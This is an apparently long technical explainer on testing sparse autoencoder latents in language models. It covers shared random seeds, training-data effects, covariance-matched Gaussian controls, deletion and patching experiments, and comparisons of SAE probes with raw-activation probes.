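Retraining can also reproduce a pattern with different latents. In a GPT-2 SAE, partly aligned latents called tiles together rebuild PC1. Retraining the SAE would reproduce a plot of these tiles, and only comparing the individual latents would show that they differ from run to run.

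### When the starting point is shared

Two SAEs can also resemble each other because they started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope had the same random seed. This could make latents at neighbouring layers look more alike than they would from the activations alone, since decoder directions may stay close to their initial values. Korznikov and colleagues found that after a tenth of a training run, most decoder directions in one SAE still had a cosine of around 0.8 with their initial values. If two latents each keep a cosine of 0.8 with a common start and otherwise point in unrelated directions, their cosine with each other is 0.64, just below the usual threshold for a match. Studies that follow a pattern from middle to late layers should therefore use a different seed at each layer.

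Starting SAEs from the same initialisation may also affect the evidence on training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. Below, "same partner" means that the encoder and decoder pairings match a feature to the same counterpart, and "shared" means that both cosine similarities also exceed 0.7.

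| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, same partner | 66.6% | 80.2% | 83.5% |
| BatchTopK, shared | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| L1, same partner | 76.2% | 83.1% | 85.3% |
| L1, shared | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction quality levelled off much earlier. One L1 SAE trained on 5 million tokens recovered 99.3% of the loss, compared with 99.5% for its reference. Other benchmark scores rose and fell without a consistent trend as the data increased. An SAE can therefore appear fully trained by the usual scores while most of its latents are still far from those it would learn with more data.

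The "same partner" figures probably overstate the agreement. Ghosh and colleagues describe three example pairs, and in two of them the latent has the same number in both dictionaries. Numbering is arbitrary and each dictionary has at least 16,384 latents, so these matches would be very unlikely unless both SAEs had started from the same weights. One of these two pairs has an average cosine below 0.2, and its latents have different descriptions. If the SAEs did share starting weights, even the stricter figures could be higher than they would be with a new seed.

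More training data can't always make SAEs learn the same latents. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on part of the data and on all of it end up with the same latents as the data grow, if training finds the best dictionary and there is only one. This guarantee doesn't apply when several dictionaries are equally good, as in Delisle and Tan's idealised case of a signal along PC1. Delisle and Tan trained on only 5 million tokens, which may have lowered the sharing rates they report for whole dictionaries. But a shortage of data can't easily explain why their top-ranked latents were unstable, because the instability mostly disappeared when they removed PC1 and trained on the same amount of data.

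The choice of training activations also affects the SAE. Ghosh and colleagues also selected activations that were as far apart as possible, which favoured long ones. At 5 million tokens, the selected activations were on average 29% longer than those in a random sample. This selection improved description scores in 79% of comparisons but worsened reconstruction. They excluded activations more than ten times the reference length, so their results don't cover massive activations.

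### Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance

A cheaper comparison needs neither a second language model nor, in its simplest form, a second SAE. The researcher records the mean μ and covariance matrix C of a layer's activations, then draws artificial activations from a normal distribution with the same two properties:

x̃ = μ + C^(1/2) ε

Here ε is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Multiplying by C^(1/2) reverses whitening, so the artificial data match the real data's variance in every direction but contain no words, clusters or rare events. Korznikov and colleagues estimated a covariance matrix for Gemma from 100,000 tokens, which takes little time compared with training an SAE.

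Matching the full covariance is important. The Gaussian controls in the random-weight study matched only the mean and standard deviation of each dimension, not how the dimensions vary together. If PC1 holds 97% of the variance but is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, each dimension has the same variance, and a control that matches only those variances has no dominant direction. Any difference between that control and the real data could be due to PC1 alone.

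The properties of the normal distribution determine most of what the matched data can reproduce:

| Pattern in a late layer | In the matched Gaussian data? |
|---|---|
| One direction with most of the variance, or low effective rank | Yes, by construction |
| High explained variance that hides poor content FVU | Yes, if PC1 dominates and the SAE rebuilds it well |
| Latents silent or always active before training because of an offset | Yes |
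| Pairs of dense latents with opposite directions | Probably, along directions with high variance |
| Larger peaks in layers with longer activations | Yes |
| Massive activations on a few tokens | No |
| Separate clusters of activations | No, though a t-SNE or UMAP plot may show false ones |
| Latents specific to a word, topic or next token | No |

The researcher can pass the artificial activations through the existing SAE to see how its latents respond to unstructured input. Training a new SAE on them takes more compute but shows what training itself produces. The second test would be a useful check on the rise in dense latents in the last two layers of Gemma 2 2B. If SAEs trained on Gaussian data show the same rise, the changing covariance is enough to explain it, and treating the individual latents as features would require other evidence.

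Massive activations complicate the comparison because they affect the covariance, but a normal distribution with the same covariance can't reproduce their rare spikes. In the earlier example, a dimension has the value 2,600 on one token in 1,000 and zero on the rest. The Gaussian version instead fluctuates moderately across all tokens, with a typical magnitude of about 55 and a largest value of only about 350 in 100,000 tokens.

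It is therefore better to fit one normal distribution to the tokens with massive activations and another to the rest, then mix them in their original proportions. The mixture would contain the spikes and the dominance of PC1, but still no information about individual words. If those two properties are enough to cause groups of cancelling latents, an SAE trained on the mixture should develop such groups.

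## Does the pattern affect the model's output?

An SAE can reconstruct a direction that has little effect on the model's output, or miss one that has a large effect. A researcher can test a pattern's effect by deleting it and measuring how much the model's prediction loss rises. It helps to do this in both the raw activation and the SAE's reconstruction, because the results can differ.

### The same deletion with and without the dictionary

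In the raw arm, the researcher chooses a direction v of length one and replaces the activation's component along it with the average:

x′ = x − (v · (x − μ))v

raw effect = L(x′) − L(x)

Here μ is the mean activation and L is the loss when the remaining blocks run on the given vector. For a single latent, v can be its decoder direction. For a cluster, v can be the difference between the cluster's mean and the mean of the other tokens.

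In the SAE arm, the model already runs on the reconstruction x̂, and the researcher removes what latent j contributes:

x̂′ = x̂ − z_j d_j

SAE effect = L(x̂′) − L(x̂)

The baseline has to be L(x̂), because the reconstruction alone raises the loss. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan measured a splice cost of 0.081, while the 50 most important latents outside the PC1 group raised the loss by an average of 0.013 each. Measured against the original model, their average effect would appear about seven times as large.

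The two arms remove different amounts along d_j. Suppose an activation has a component of 5 along d_j, of which latent j supplies 3, overlapping latents supply 1.5 and the reconstruction error accounts for 0.5. The raw arm removes all 5 (if the mean is zero), but the SAE arm removes only 3. The researcher can bring the arms closer by removing d_j from the contributions of every latent that overlaps with it.

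Delisle and Tan's results allow this comparison for PC1 in middle blocks. The table shows how much the loss rises from replacing the PC1 component of the raw activation with its mean, and from removing the PC1 part of a large group of latents aligned with PC1.

| Model | Raw arm | SAE arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.01 | 2.15 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.87 | 6.11 |
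| Gemma-2-9B | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The arms agree to within 7%, as expected when SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly. But this result holds only for the latents as a group. Deleting GPT-2's top 50 latents one at a time has effects on the loss that sum to 4.83, while deleting all 455 aligned latents together, including every tile, raises the loss by only 2.39. The single deletions do extra damage because they break the cancellation between tiles.

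### Four possible outcomes

| Raw arm | SAE arm | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Effect | The model depends on the direction, and the SAE represents it |
| Effect | No effect | The SAE missed the direction, or other latents carry it |
| No effect | Effect | The effect comes from how the SAE divides the activation, or from running the model on x̂ |
| No effect | No effect | The model doesn't need the direction here, or can replace it |

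An effect in both arms of the experiment is the best evidence that the model uses a pattern. But it doesn't show that the latent is one of the model's own units, because several sets of latents can reconstruct the same direction.

When only the raw arm shows an effect, the drop in performance from splicing in x̂ helps to explain why. If the SAE missed the direction, x̂ never contained it, so the baseline already includes the damage from losing it. If splicing in x̂ does little damage, the direction is probably still in x̂ and spread over other latents, as happens with absorption.

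An effect that appears only in the SAE arm usually indicates a fault in the dictionary, and tiles are the clearest case. The reconstruction can also make the model more sensitive to deletions that would normally have little effect. To separate these explanations, the researcher adds the error back by deleting the latent's contribution from x instead of x̂, which leaves the rest of the original activation in place. If the effect persists, the reconstruction error did not cause it.

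If neither arm shows an effect, the model may still use the pattern. The same information may exist elsewhere in the activation, or the test texts may not need it. Later parts of the model can also compensate. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues on normally inactive components that compensate when another component is removed.

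### What replaces the deleted value

Suppose a model's activation along some direction is always between 95 and 105, with a mean of 100. Setting it to zero changes it by about 100, while setting it to the mean changes it by at most 5. Zeroing therefore tests whether the model's output depends on the constant part of the activation, and using the mean tests whether it depends on the variation. Zeroing massive activations ruins Llama 2 7B's performance, but replacing them with their averages from other texts restores it.

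An overall mean can still be too crude a replacement for PC1's component, so Delisle and Tan also replaced the component with its average at the same token position. For comparison, they removed two other directions. The table gives the rise in loss.

| Model | PC1, overall mean | PC1, position mean | PC2 | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
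| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.87 | 1.86 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.33 | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.00 |

In GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, the position average repairs nearly all the damage. These models depend on PC1 having its usual value at each position, but hardly on its value in a particular text. In Pythia-6.9B and Qwen, much of the damage remains, which would make sense if some of their massive activations fall on full stops or line breaks, whose positions vary between texts.

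Latents need a different kind of replacement because they are zero on most tokens. If a latent fires at 8 on 1% of tokens, its mean is 0.08, so mean replacement almost switches it off where it fires and adds a little everywhere else. Resampling replaces the latent's value with a random one from its activations on other texts. If the draws include zeros, most of them are zero, so resampling also usually switches the latent off.

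The choice of replacement values can change which latents look important. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8% of the top 50 latents recurred in a second SAE when the replacement values included zeros, compared with 96.5% when positive values were exchanged only for other positive values. Gradient-based estimates, which avoid running the model once per latent, can also give different results. In Gemma-2-9B, the top 50 recurred 92% of the time when ranked by zeroing and 16% when ranked by gradient times activation.

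### Which directions make a fair comparison?

The random directions in the table are a weak control for testing whether PC1 is special. In GPT-2, PC1 holds 97% of the variance and a random direction in 768 dimensions holds about 0.13% on average, so deleting the random direction changes the activation far less.

One remedy is to move each activation in a random direction by the same distance that deleting v moved it. This has the same weakness that Lee and Heimersheim found in earlier tests of SAE errors, which is that activations barely vary along most random directions. A better control also matches variance, for instance by deleting another direction along which the activations vary as much as they do along v.

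Researchers can compare an ordinary latent with others that have a similar firing rate and strength. PC1 in GPT-2 has no such match, because all other directions together hold only 3% of the variance, so the effect per unit of variance is more informative. PC2 holds at most that 3%, but deleting it does more than a third as much damage as deleting PC1, which makes its effect per unit of variance at least 11 times as large. In Gemma-2-9B, deleting PC2 lowers the loss. A direction's variance is therefore a poor guide to its effect, and researchers should report whether the loss rises or falls in any such test.

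### The first token and the normalisation

An experiment can include the start-of-text token by editing it, by counting the prediction made there, or both. Later tokens attend to this token, so editing it alone can raise the loss at all other positions, even if its own prediction is left out of the average.

The choice of tokens also changes which direction the researcher is testing. In Gemma-2-2B, PC1 explains 77% of the variance over all tokens, 15% when it is recalculated without special tokens, and 9% when the model runs without its start marker. "Deleting PC1" would therefore be a different test in each case, so the researcher should fit the direction on the same tokens that the test edits.

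Deleting v also affects the output indirectly, through normalisation. Suppose an activation has a component of 30 along v and other content of length 10, for a total length of 31.6. Deleting v leaves a length of 10, so the next normalisation makes the remaining content about 3.2 times larger than it would have been with v present. The output may therefore change a great deal even if no later weight uses v.

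*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tested one pair of nullspace latents with the normalisation frozen. The frozen run shows the direction's effect through the weights, and the difference from the ordinary run shows its effect through rescaling. The ordinary run includes both effects, so it shows whether the model uses the direction at all, whereas a frozen run alone would have made this pair look nearly useless.

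### What changes near the output

After the last block, a direction's effect on the next-token scores follows from simple algebra. If u_t is the unembedding vector for token t, with any fixed gains from the normalisation included, and s is the normalisation's scale factor, removing a component of size a along v changes the score by

Δscore_t = −a(u_t · v) / s

as long as s stays frozen. The researcher can calculate this for the whole vocabulary and list the tokens whose scores change most. Alphabet latents stand out in such a list because the tokens share a first letter.

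Only differences between scores affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but adding 5 to one token's score and 4 to the rest makes that token more likely. A large component of the residual stream can therefore have almost no effect on the prediction. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* cites earlier work reporting that the directions the unembedding maps almost to zero account for a substantial part of the residual stream's length.

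The token lists for these directions can also mislead. Nullspace latents typically promote tokens that the model barely saw in training, so a reader could take the latents for noise, although some of them affect the model's confidence. Researchers who list the promoted tokens should therefore also report how much the output probabilities change when they delete the direction.

When the pattern is deleted after the last block, no later block can compensate, so a null result is stronger evidence that the pattern doesn't affect the output than it would be in a middle layer. Attention also can't carry the change to other tokens, so the deletion affects only the prediction at the same position. A pattern confined to the first token has therefore lost almost all its influence by then.

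Researchers often apply the unembedding to earlier layers too, skipping the remaining blocks. This can reveal a prediction that is already forming, but many directions carry information for later blocks and can't be meaningfully interpreted as next-token scores. Later blocks may also cancel or transform a component. The scores are especially unreliable for tokens with massive activations that the model has not yet cancelled.

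Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 component from an early MLP layer's output and later restored PC1's original value in the middle of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the removal raised the loss from 2.60 to 10.91, and restoring the value only lowered it to 10.82, because the removal had already disrupted the blocks in between. In Pythia-6.9B, the same repair undid about three quarters of a much smaller rise. A readout at the middle layer would therefore miss PC1's effects on the earlier blocks.

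### Can an intervention create the effect it finds?

Deleting a direction tests what the model loses. Activation patching instead tests whether a value from one run can change the result of another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If the researcher copies an activation from the first run into the second and the answer becomes "Paris", that activation seems to carry the location. Subspace patching copies only the component along a chosen direction:

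x_B′ = x_B + (v · x_A − v · x_B)v

Makelov and colleagues argue that this can switch on a pathway that the model does not normally use. In a toy example, a network with input x has three hidden numbers, x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second plus the third. The output is therefore always x, and it comes entirely from the third number. The first number is disconnected because no weight links it to the output, and the second is dormant because it is zero for every input.

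Now patch a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, whose hidden numbers are 1, 0 and 1.

| Direction patched | Hidden numbers afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Third number only | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Equal mix of first and second | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| All three numbers | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |

Patching along either direction changes the output to 5, but the mixed direction does so through a number that is always zero in normal use. The disconnected part differs between the inputs, and the patch transfers that difference to the dormant part, which can affect the output.

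MLP layers offer many opportunities for this. GPT-2 Small's MLP layers compress 3,072 hidden numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues searched these layers by training a direction to have the desired effect. In their task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model has to name the recipient, Mary.

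Researchers found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the two names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributes very little to this task. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that in their results, patching this direction cut the score difference between the names by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer widened it by 8%.

Editing a layer's weights can rewrite a fact even when that layer does not seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by creating the same kind of pathway. Being able to control a model's output by changing one part of it is therefore weak evidence that the relevant information is stored there.

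Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" because they think these are real facts about how distributed representations work, and that natural activations will nearly always vary in some directions that later weights ignore. They also criticise the test meant to detect the problem, which keeps only the part of a direction that the next weights can read and checks whether the effect survives. In the toy network, the readable part of the third number's direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it raises the output from 1 to only 1.8. This direction therefore fails the test, although Makelov and colleagues consider it sound.

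The figure is 1.8 because the readable part has a length of only 0.45, while the patching formula assumes a length of one. After rescaling, the output reaches the full 5, but it also does so with the mixed direction. Wu and colleagues' broader point still holds, since neither version of the test separates the good direction from the bad one in this example.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the GPT-2 experiment failed to find any relevant structure. The patches in MLP layers changed the model's answer as intended in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time. This objection weakens the claim that the patch makes the model behave as if the names had been reordered, but a 46.7% drop in the score difference is still large for a layer that has so little effect as a whole.

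When a direction has an irregular plot, a successful patch alone doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction. Comparing the patch's effect with that of patching the whole activation helps, but imperfectly. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that even the direction Makelov and colleagues validated as genuine has a larger effect than the whole activation. Checking the size of the edit doesn't help, because a patch along one direction is never larger than the full difference between the two activations.

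It is safer to choose the direction without reference to the output, as with PC1 or a difference between group means, because training a direction to change the output favours any pathway that works, including dormant ones. Makelov and colleagues also consider patches in the residual stream less prone to this problem than patches inside MLP layers. Some risk remains near the output, because directions that the unembedding almost ignores could serve as the disconnected direction.

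### Dictionaries against raw activations on practical tasks

If SAE latents matched the units a model uses, they should be useful for practical work. The obvious comparison is a linear probe on the raw activation. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on four text datasets covering sentiment, news topics and emotions. The table gives the classifiers' average accuracy. Guessing evenly between the classes would give about 35%.

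| Classifier's input | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 80.0% | 86.4% | 86.2% |
| Raw activation without PC1 | 80.0% | 86.4% | 86.3% |
| PC1 alone | 38.2% | 38.4% | 38.7% |
| Best 100 latents | 79.0% | 83.3% | 82.0% |
| Best 20 latents | 75.1% | 79.4% | 78.9% |
| 20 random active latents | 47.8% | 45.5% | 46.7% |

In every model, the classifier is one to four percentage points more accurate with the raw activation than with the best 100 latents. The raw activation has one advantage in this comparison, because it gives the classifier between 768 and 4,096 numbers instead of 100. The 100 latents keep most of the accuracy and are easier to inspect.

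Removing PC1 raises Qwen's loss by 5.87, more than any other deletion in the earlier table, but makes no difference to the classifier. PC1 is therefore important to the model's output even though it is not useful for these tasks, and judging it by the tasks alone would lead to the wrong conclusion that it is irrelevant to the model.

SAEs have also done poorly in larger comparisons. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested probes under difficult conditions, such as scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. SAE probes did best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that probes on raw activations detected harmful intent in prompts better than SAE probes did, including in kinds of prompts absent from training. AxBench, a 2025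 benchmark, covers detecting concepts and steering a model's output. Taking the difference between group means was among the best methods for detection, prompting was best for steering, and SAEs were not competitive at either.

Some results from 2026 are more favourable to SAEs. Delisle and Tan compared SAEs with principal components, using 64 numbers per token for each, apart from PC1. Even when the 64 strongest components were chosen separately for each token, they left 36% of GPT-2's content variance unexplained, compared with 14% for the SAE. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 59% and 25%. The SAE has four times as many directions to choose from, but it does give a much more compact description.

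Editing latents also worked better once PC1-aligned ones were excluded from the ranking. The second version of the test that switches a model between "is" and "are" was applied to the SAE's reconstruction. In that version, edits to five latents succeeded 67% of the time in Pythia-1.4B and 34% in GPT-2, whereas they never succeeded with the original ranking. In the first version, editing one latent had nearly the same effect as editing all five, and the matching latents from a second SAE worked about equally well. Success with two SAEs is better evidence for a stable direction in the model than success with one.

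On the task with Mary and John, editing five latents succeeded in only 12% of cases in GPT-2 and in less than 4% in the other models. The success rate depends on the strength of the edit. In the first "is" and "are" test, doubling the strength raised GPT-2's success rate from 9% to 49%, and halving it reduced the rate to zero.

None of these scores can be used to tell where a pattern came from. Korznikov and colleagues obtained similar scores on several tasks from dictionaries with random parts, so a latent can be useful even if the SAE did not discover it. A poor score does not show that a direction is an artefact, because a real direction may be irrelevant to the task. To connect a task to a disputed cluster, a researcher would have to remove the cluster's latents from the classifier's input, retrain the classifier, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number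 of other latents of similar frequency and strength. Even a clear drop would show only that the cluster carries information about the task, and the two-arm deletion would still be needed to test whether the model uses it.
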